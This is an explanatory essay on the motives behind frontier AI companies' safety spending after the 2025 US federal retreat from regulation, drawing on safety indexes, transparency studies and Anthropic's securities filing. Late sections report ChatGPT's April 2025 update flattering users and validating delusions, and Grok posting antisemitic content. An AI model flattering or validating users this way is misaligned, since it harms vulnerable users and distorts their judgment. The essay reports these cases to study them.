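# Why AI Companies Might Keep Investing in Safety Without a Threat of Regulation

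## What needs explaining, and how a motive can be tested

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they publish some account of the results. Occasionally one of them holds back a release. All this takes safety effort, meaning the money, staff time and computing time a developer spends, or the delays it accepts, to reduce harm from its models. For most of the industry's history, hardly any law has required this effort.

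On a simple economic view, such effort should not last. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argued that managers rarely act on behalf of the public when they have a choice. A firm that restrains itself bears costs that its rivals avoid, and unless it gets something in return, they undercut it until it has to leave the market. Some outside pressure must therefore make restraint pay, and Lenox considered the threat of government regulation the most obvious one.

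A familiar explanation is that AI developers take precautions now so that governments will not impose stricter ones later. But a company might also be protecting its reputation, legal position, sales or workforce, or its founders might mean what they say about the danger. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the threat of regulation fades, and in 2025 the US federal government withdrew its main AI safety policy.

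### Effort that outsiders can see, and effort that they cannot

Most of what the public knows about AI companies' safety work comes from documents the companies publish. In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In a system card, which some companies call a model card, it reports how a model was tested and what safeguards it has at release. Anyone can count these documents, compare them and notice when one is late.

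Other precautions are hard for the public to see. One is securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief who copies them has the model. Another is the time testers get before a release. Developers also set rules for internal deployment, the use of a model by their own staff, which can begin well before the public hears of the model. Outsiders learn about these precautions mostly from leaks, former employees or the company itself.

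Either of the two parts can change without the other. A company in a hurry might cut its testing from six weeks to two and still publish a system card as long as the last one. A company can also publicly promise far more than it privately spends. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a safety team, and later left that team with 1% to 2%.

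Whether a precaution is public can also indicate the motive behind it. A developer that wants to reassure legislators has to show them its precautions, so the threat of regulation mainly rewards what it publishes. Someone who fears the harm itself has as much reason to secure the model weights as to publish a description of that security.

### The regulatory-threat explanation

The idea is much older than frontier AI. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) opened with examples from other industries. In 1995, six large Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling privately traded derivatives to head off legal restrictions. The technical director of the US appliance makers' association said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

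Maxwell and colleagues modelled the idea as a three-stage game about pollution. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide, based on the result, whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides press the government, which then sets a policy. In the last stage, the firms produce and compete under whatever rules exist. A firm can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that consumers no longer think it is worth the time and money.

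The game implies that firms restrain themselves voluntarily when new rules are a real prospect that they can still avert. If organising costs consumers too much, they will never enter politics, and firms would waste money on voluntary abatement. If organising is very cheap, firms may find it too expensive to keep consumers out and may give up trying, so a greater threat need not produce more effort.

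Under this explanation, an AI developer publishes a safety framework and a system card so that legislators see less need for a statute, or so that any statute they pass resembles what the company already does. Part of the explanation's appeal is that it applies to cynical companies as well as conscientious ones, because the developer need not care about the harm. Its central prediction is that safety effort rises as binding rules become more likely and falls as they become less likely. Managers respond to the threat of regulation they expect over the life of their plans, so a change of government matters only to the extent that they think it will last.

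Some evidence supports the mechanism. Maxwell and colleagues studied US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time, and found that total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups per head as a measure of how likely each state was to regulate. Heavy pollution might lead people to join such groups, so the researchers used two-stage least squares, a statistical method meant to remove that reverse influence. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases.

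The result supports the explanation but does not separate the threat of regulation from other motives. Members of conservation groups also buy products, talk to neighbours and complain to newspapers, so a polluter in a state with many of them risks its reputation as well as new rules. From 1987, the federal government also required companies to disclose their toxic releases. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that disclosure increased the threat of regulation in most states, but it would also have made a bad record more embarrassing. A later case suggests a motive other than the threat of regulation. In 2004, a growing number of US companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions although the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. However, some of them may have been preparing for a different administration.

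### The federal retreat of 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety test results to the federal government, among other things. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day in office. In July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reads the plan as treating AI policy almost exclusively as a response to an arms race, and as calling for curbs on state regulation and the removal of barriers to innovation. He calls the period a "regulatory drought" because he sees little organised political support for mandates in Washington and strong industry pressure against them.

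The retreat from regulation is an imperfect test of motive because the European Union kept its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted a law on frontier AI that September. A developer that sells in both places and kept up its safety effort may have been responding to those laws.

### Five other motives

A developer may fear that a harmful incident or a reputation for carelessness would drive away users and investors. It may also fear having to pay damages to people its models have harmed. Banks, hospitals and other business customers may refuse a model whose maker cannot document its tests and safeguards. The few people who can build frontier models may leave, or never join, a company they think is reckless. The founders may also believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent one.

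Liability counts here as a rival explanation to the threat of regulation, even though both work through the state, because it rests on law that already exists. People injured by a product or by someone else's negligence could sue long before any legislature took an interest in AI, and they still can if Congress never passes an AI statute. Revoking an executive order doesn't change that exposure. A bill that would create a new right to sue AI companies, however, counts as a threat of regulation, because until it passes it is a prospect of new rules.

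In practice the boundary is slightly blurred. Arbel points out that good safety practices, once established in an industry, can become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts use to judge negligence. So a precaution that companies adopted to please legislators can raise what existing law expects of everyone.

### Where the ordinary incentives fall short

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by OpenAI researchers, is one of the fullest early accounts of these incentives. It starts from the economics of product safety, in which a company's incentives come from market forces, liability law and regulation by industry or government. Well-informed buyers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that sells such products loses its reputation. Liability and regulation correct the cases where the market fails.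 Askell and colleagues expected each of these incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products.

Market forces depend on what buyers know. A passenger cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and an AI company's customers are in much the same position with a neural network, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. Waiting to learn from accidents is risky when the first serious one may be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its system is either, and if it is overconfident, it will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Market forces also do not account for harm to people who are not customers. When a court buys software to assess defendants before trial, the defendants bear the consequences of the software's errors.

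Liability protects some of those outsiders, but Askell and colleagues saw gaps in it too. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that a court would struggle to attribute them to one company. Others may be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A developer that couldn't cover the damage it caused, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has reason to give too little weight to catastrophic risks like these.

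They also had little confidence in regulation. Regulators would need to understand a fast-moving technology in detail, companies could move to a country with looser rules, and rules written in reaction to events might come too late.

Competition then works against whatever incentives remain. If one company cuts its safety spending to finish sooner, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They can all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not behave like this. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces together have raised the minimum level of safety in established industries.

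Their argument needs at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, and they granted that latecomers sometimes do better. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, but called this a worst case and did not find it plausible. In their view, employees and founders who care about the consequences will nearly always push for more caution.

OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), adds that such problems generally arise where outside regulation is weak or absent. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, is based on a similar expectation that without regulation, market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety.

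A company underinvests in safety when it spends less than would be best for society. A developer that kept its safety teams and system cards through 2025 would not prove Askell and colleagues wrong, because its effort could hold steady and still be far too low. If the regulatory-threat explanation is right, however, effort should fall when the threat does.

### A simple model of effort

A small model shows why even that claim is hard to test. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *s* be a developer's safety effort and let six letters stand for the strength of its motives: T for regulatory threat, R for reputation, L for liability, C for business customers, E for employees and B for the founders' beliefs. Each further unit of effort brings the developer a benefit of T + R + L + C + E + B. Each further unit also costs more than the one before, because the cheap precautions come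 first. If the total cost is *ks*²/2, the next unit costs *ks*, and the developer stops where benefit and cost meet:

*s* = (T + R + L + C + E + B) / *k*

The letter *k* measures how costly effort is. Competition raises it, since a month of testing costs more when a rival may release first.

If T = 4, R = 2, L = 1, C = 2, E = 1 and B = 2, the motives add up to 12, and with *k* = 1, effort is also 12.

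| Case | Sum of motives | *k* | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six motives present | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Regulatory threat removed | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Threat kept, competition sharper | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Threat reduced from 4 to 3 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat removed, founders' belief up from 2 to 6 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Effort falls by a third, to 8, if the threat is removed or if the threat stays and *k* rises to 1.5. An observer who sees only the fall cannot tell which happened, so the fall does not by itself show that the threat mattered. This is a practical difficulty because competition among frontier developers was intense in 2025.

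Steady effort is just as ambiguous. If European and state rules preserved most of the threat, effort might slip only from 12 to 11, a drop nobody outside the company would notice. Or the threat might vanish while the founders grow more alarmed by what their models can do, and effort would stay at 12.

Comparing companies can test a motive better than studying one company's history. If the threat of regulation disappears, effort should fall most at companies where the threat had supplied most of the motive, whereas a rise in *k* shared by all companies cuts their effort by the same proportion. Maxwell and colleagues used similar logic when they compared states with stronger and weaker conservation movements.

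Among other simplifications, the model assumes that more regulation always means more effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) dispute this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a general-purpose developer invests first, specialist firms then build on its work, and a regulator sets minimum levels of safety. A weak minimum can leave safety lower than no minimum, because the parties' interests diverge. Tsoy (2026) found no such effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models competition among the specialist firms and their bargaining with the developer in more detail. The result therefore seems to depend on how one models the market.

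Tsoy also finds that when firms using an AI model compete with one another, they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer that supplies the model may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of its precautions. However, Tsoy's main analysis assumes a single developer and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does little to weaken the argument that a race between frontier developers makes caution more expensive.

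### What a securities filing is worth as evidence

Companies rarely document their motives, and they choose what to say about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, deserves more attention than a press release. A company must file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation* (2026).

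According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others affected by its conduct. A separate trust elects most of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

The part of the filing useful for studying motives is the list of risk factors, where a company tells prospective shareholders what could damage their investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX, which went public earlier in the year, had 38 pages of them.

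The risk factors in a registration statement are stronger evidence than interviews because investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission. A commentator at The State of AI, a small news site, wrote that Anthropic's talk of existential risk had for years done the company little harm and had helped set its brand apart, but that in a prospectus the same talk becomes a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy the stock.

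The same liability encourages companies to pad their lists of risks. A company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out but seldom does for including an unnecessary one, so lawyers put in everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), called S-1s mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thought some passages mattered. He also found that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The Commission reviews such a filing before the company can go public, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it submitted a confidential draft in June, but the cover carries the standard notice that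 the Commission has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

Risk factors are also limited to harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A founder's fear for the public would normally appear among the risk factors only where the harm would also hurt the company, so its absence would not be evidence that the founder is insincere. In their letter to prospective shareholders, in the same filing, the founders do discuss values and dangers. But the letter's purpose is to present the company to buyers, so it deserves the same caution as any sales document.

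A risk factor is therefore decent evidence that managers recognise a way poor safety could cost the company money. It is much weaker evidence that this cost drives their decisions, and weaker still for decisions they made a year or more earlier. Specific wording is stronger evidence than a stock phrase, and a warning is stronger evidence when competitors do not also give it.

A passage quoted by the Associated Press shows the limits of testing a company's motive. Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. In October 2026, well into the federal retreat, the company still counted new government action among its business risks. It listed damage to its reputation in the same sentence and did not say which it feared more.

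## What frontier developers did in 2025

The promises that companies had already made still stood after the federal retreat. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to look for flaws in their own models by attacking them, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. They said they would keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

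### The position at the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the points, and the whole team settled the rest.

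The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average understates how well frontier developers did, because some of the signatories develop few models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%.

Scores varied widely by subject. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

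The companies did worst on model-weight security, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives the average as 23%. The difference comes down to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in one place and none in another.)

A zero means that a company had published no evidence, not that it had done nothing. A company could guard its weights closely without saying so, partly because describing a defence can help an attacker. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed before the federal retreat and gives no evidence of how they behaved afterwards. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much of the disclosed work the companies would have done without making any commitments.

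### Expert grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, has graded AI companies since 2024. Its staff collect company documents, research and benchmark results, and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas:

- risk assessment, which is mostly testing for dangerous capabilities
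- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems more capable than people
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The overall score averages the panel's grades, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C and so on.

The Future of Life Institute published two editions of its AI Safety Index in 2025. The July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence from 24 March to 24 June, after President Trump had revoked the Biden order but before the AI Action Plan. The December edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November. Another edition followed in July 2026, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three companies.

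| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | Failed; seventh of nine |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | Fourth of nine |

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies are low, but they did not fall sharply when the federal government pulled back from AI regulation, and they may even have improved at first. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2025, Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta a D.

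Between July and December 2025, the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all improved their grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. On risk assessment, Anthropic rose from C+ to B, OpenAI from C to B and Google DeepMind from C− to C+. Google DeepMind's safety framework grade rose from D+ to C+. Over the same months, Anthropic fell from A− to B− on governance, Google DeepMind from B to C on information sharing, and OpenAI from B to C− on current harms.

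Part of the improvement may come from how the Future of Life Institute scores companies, because a company can raise its score by explaining more without taking any new precautions. The Institute counts answering its questionnaire as information sharing, and its staff listed completing the questionnaire as part of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's progress for December. The answers also gave the panel details it could not have found elsewhere, such as how the companies handle whistleblowers.

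The December edition also added indicators for signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, and the panel grew from six members to eight. After these changes, Anthropic's rise of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful, and even Google DeepMind's rise of 0.32 should be read with some caution. In 2026, a drop of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's letter grade from C+ to C.

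The Institute's views are another reason to treat the grades with care. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI. This probably affects how harshly they grade more than whether grades rise or fall between editions, since many of the same people graded each one. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade in 2026, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their weights, whose customers can add whatever controls they need.

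SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, produced a similar ranking in 2025, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter. SaferAI rated all 12 companies it examined as weak or very weak.

### More frameworks, with weaker promises

Visible safety effort grew most clearly in 2025 in the publication of safety frameworks. Meta and xAI had both published one by November. xAI's was still a draft in the summer, and the panel graded it D+ both then and after the company finished it.

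Google DeepMind revised its framework to cover harmful manipulation, the risk that a model could be used to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. The European Code of Practice lists the same risk, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites the revision as a sign that the Code was affecting what companies wrote. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed part of it, and Meta did not sign.

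The rise in visible safety effort is hard to interpret, because the European duties took effect and California passed its law between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes further updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as American and European deadlines approached.

A longer framework can also contain weaker commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. The Institute does not date each change, so some may have happened in 2025 and others in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

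The panel called these changes "moving the goalposts" but raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute scorecard. OpenAI's grade stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The panel credited Anthropic for a comparatively detailed document and a commitment to outside audits, but urged it to restore the promise to pause. Counting frameworks or their pages would not have revealed the loss of that promise, the most expensive commitment in them.

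### What companies disclosed about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness in general, not only about safety. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked whether 13 developers disclosed 100 pieces of information about their main model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with problems after release. Two researchers scored each item separately, and companies could then correct the results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

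Some of that fall comes from changes in how transparency was measured. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Others became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities vaguely, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time and scored between 14 and 32, according to the web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

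Changes at individual companies are more informative, because every company faced the same new questions. The next table shows the change for each of the six companies for which Wan and colleagues report one, and how many of the five points on risks and the five on safeguards each company earned in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Risks, 2025 | Safeguards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
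| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

(The paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but the figures here are the ones that fit its overall average.)

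Mistral's drop in score probably overstates how much the company changed. Fourteen developers wrote their own reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to search public documents for information about them, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Anthropic's five-point drop may have the same cause. That same year, Anthropic began answering the questionnaire for the other index.

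That explanation doesn't work for Meta or OpenAI, which submitted reports in both years. Google and Amazon also did, and they lost far fewer points under the same rules. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but they can't easily explain on their own why one company lost 29 points and another lost two.

It is less clear whether the drop concerns safety. OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points on what went into its model. Wan and colleagues link the general secrecy about these inputs to copyright lawsuits over training data and to competition over computing power. But OpenAI earned as many points as Anthropic on risks and safeguards, and more than Google, so its low total is poor evidence that it had become careless about safety reporting. Meta's low total is more worrying because it earned only one of the ten points on risks and safeguards.

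*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats the fall in transparency as real but notes that the criteria changed. It seems that Meta became much less open and OpenAI probably somewhat less so, while the evidence of decline at Google, Amazon and Anthropic is weak.

### Testing before release

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Anthropic was the only company that had run trials with human participants to study biological risk.

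The panel thought the leading companies had slightly improved their system cards. But one reviewer complained that companies usually didn't explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. The reviewer also had very low confidence that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

Wan and colleagues gave each developer a point if it had tested its model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only four of the 13 developers earned the point: Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. Google, assessed on Gemini 2.5, did not. A company could miss the point by testing too little or by publishing too late or too little, so the score alone does not show why Google missed it.

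Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon named the outside organisations they had hired to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. In its December edition, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier developers rarely report their models' results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

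The panel's risk assessment grades for Anthropic and OpenAI improved in late 2025, but both fell from B back to C+ in July 2026, level with Google DeepMind's. The models were more capable by then, so the same tests may have looked less adequate.

### Precautions the public cannot see

Evidence about hidden effort is much poorer, and one apparent improvement is mostly illusory. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that eleven of 16 companies had published nothing about how they secured their model weights. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 had described how they prevented theft or unauthorised release. They attribute part of the improvement to their own index, because some companies disclosed the information at the researchers' request.

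However, the two studies cover different companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned the point in 2025, and all four had already published something about weight security by the end of 2024. Meta had published nothing that counted in either study, though the question matters less for a company that gives away its main model's weights. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from smaller developers that were not in the earlier study. There is no sign that frontier developers' disclosure of weight security changed much.

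Computing power is even harder to track. The transparency index includes a question about how a company divides it among the teams that build and release its model. An honest answer would show whether a safety team was getting the computing power its company had promised, which was the problem at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points on any of the nine questions about computing power. Google and xAI earned one each, for disclosing where theirs came from.

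In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety-team capacity it had lost. This suggests that hidden effort fell, though not necessarily in 2025. A year later, the Institute saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before its staff began using a model widely, instead of afterwards. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover internal deployment, although the policy doesn't show how the company applies it.

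Neither index records how many weeks testers had with a model, or how often a safety concern delayed a release.

### The record by company

The next table shows whether each company's visible effort rose, held steady or fell in 2025. There is too little public evidence to judge how hidden effort changed at any of the five, so the last column lists only the available clues.

| Company | Visible effort in 2025 | Clues about hidden effort |
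|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held overall. Its grades for testing and its framework rose, its governance grade fell, and it stopped writing its own report for the transparency index. | It described its weight security, as it had in 2024. It did not disclose how it divided computing power. |
| OpenAI | Mixed. Its overall safety score rose, but its transparency score fell by 14 points. | It described its weight security, as it had in 2024. The Institute urged it to rebuild lost safety-team capacity. |
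| Google DeepMind | Rose overall. It revised its framework and its safety score improved, but Google earned no point for publishing risk results when it released Gemini 2.5. | Google described its weight security, as it had in 2024. It did not name outside testers. |
| Meta | Mixed. It published a framework, but its transparency score fell by almost half. | It did not name outside testers or describe any protection against weight theft. |
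| xAI | Held at a low level. It finished its framework, while its safety score slipped slightly. | The Institute called for more testing before release than Grok 4 had received. |

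## Reputation with the public and investors

A developer that cared mainly about its public image would publish a safety framework before it spent money on precautions nobody can see. The record of 2025 roughly fits this pattern, though there is too little evidence about unseen precautions to be sure. Public image makes models safer only if people notice failures, blame the right company and then do something that costs it money.

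### From an incident to a precaution

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, the user posts the conversation online, and journalists report it and name the company. Some customers leave, and investors who expect lower sales put a lower value on the company. A company that foresees this has a reason to test for the fault before release. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected companies with a better reputation for safety to attract more customers and better staff.

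Any of these steps can fail. Let Δ be the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of an incident, *v* the chance that the public hears about the incident, *a* the chance that people blame the right company, and *D* what the company then loses. To a company that thinks only about the damage an incident would do to its name, the precaution is worth:

Δ × *v* × *a* × *D*

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of an incident by ten percentage points, and the company would lose $1 billion if the public blamed it for the incident. If the public always heard about such incidents and blamed the right company, the precaution would be worth $100 million. If the public hears about half of them and blames the right company for four in five of those, the precaution is worth $40 million, and the company has no reputational reason to spend more than that on it.

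Precautions the public never sees can still protect a company's reputation, because good security can prevent a theft that would make the news. A published safety framework can also help prevent incidents, and it improves the company's reputation before anything has gone wrong.

If readers remember only that "AI" did something alarming, the careless company can escape much of the blame, and careful companies can receive some of it. The loss *D* may also be small. Angry users may stay because they are used to the product, or because the alternatives have had incidents of their own.

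If reputation drives safety effort, we would expect companies to put more effort into precautions the public can see than into those it can't. They would probably fix faults when they are publicized, even if they knew about them earlier. Companies with many users or a reputation for caution would probably do more than obscure ones. The federal retreat from regulation would probably make little difference, because customers and journalists could still complain.

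### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

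By then users had spread word of ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported outright delusions, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. He found OpenAI's first statement rather thin, and thought it more notable that the company had posted one on its news site at all.

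In that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods, let more users test models before release and widen its evaluations. It published a longer post-mortem on 2 May. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the post-mortem's main lesson was that developers should test for personality faults as they would for any other safety risk.

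The sequence only weakly supports the prediction that fixes follow publicity. Users noticed the flattery soon after release, so there was little time when OpenAI could have known about the problem and the public did not. A company that cared only about its users' wellbeing might have acted on the same day OpenAI did. The promise of better testing is more informative because it concerns future faults that nobody has complained about yet, although it is weak evidence until someone checks whether OpenAI kept it.

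It is also unclear how many users, if any, OpenAI lost in this case. The company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no figure for those who had left. It clearly took the criticism seriously, but it may have acted before many users left, or few may ever have intended to leave.

The cause of the model's flattery suggests that user opinion doesn't always make models safer. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and its training draws on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users apparently rewarded individual flattering answers, then objected to the model that resulted. Training a model to please users in the moment can therefore produce behaviour that later embarrasses the company.

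### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on X, Elon Musk's social network, where anyone can read its replies. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve it, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported that complaints followed.

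That evening xAI said that it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On 11 July it apologised and blamed outdated code that had let other users' posts, including extremist ones, influence Grok. It said it had removed the code and reworked the whole system.

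The incident should have given xAI a strong reputational motive to improve safety, because the posts were public and clearly came from its chatbot. xAI responded within hours, but it fixed only the fault that everyone had seen. The Future of Life Institute's two 2025 safety indexes came out before and after the incident, and xAI's low grades barely changed between them, so there is no sign that the embarrassment led to broader safety effort.

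Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and that the European Commission was approached about Grok's comments on Polish politicians. xAI may therefore have responded quickly partly because of foreign regulators, even though the threat of federal regulation in the United States had receded.

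### What share prices can show

Investors' reactions are easier to measure than users' when a company's shares trade publicly. In an event study, researchers estimate how the share price would have moved without an incident, usually from the movement of the whole market. They subtract this estimate from the actual movement and add up the differences over several days. The total, called the cumulative abnormal return, is an estimate of what the incident cost shareholders.

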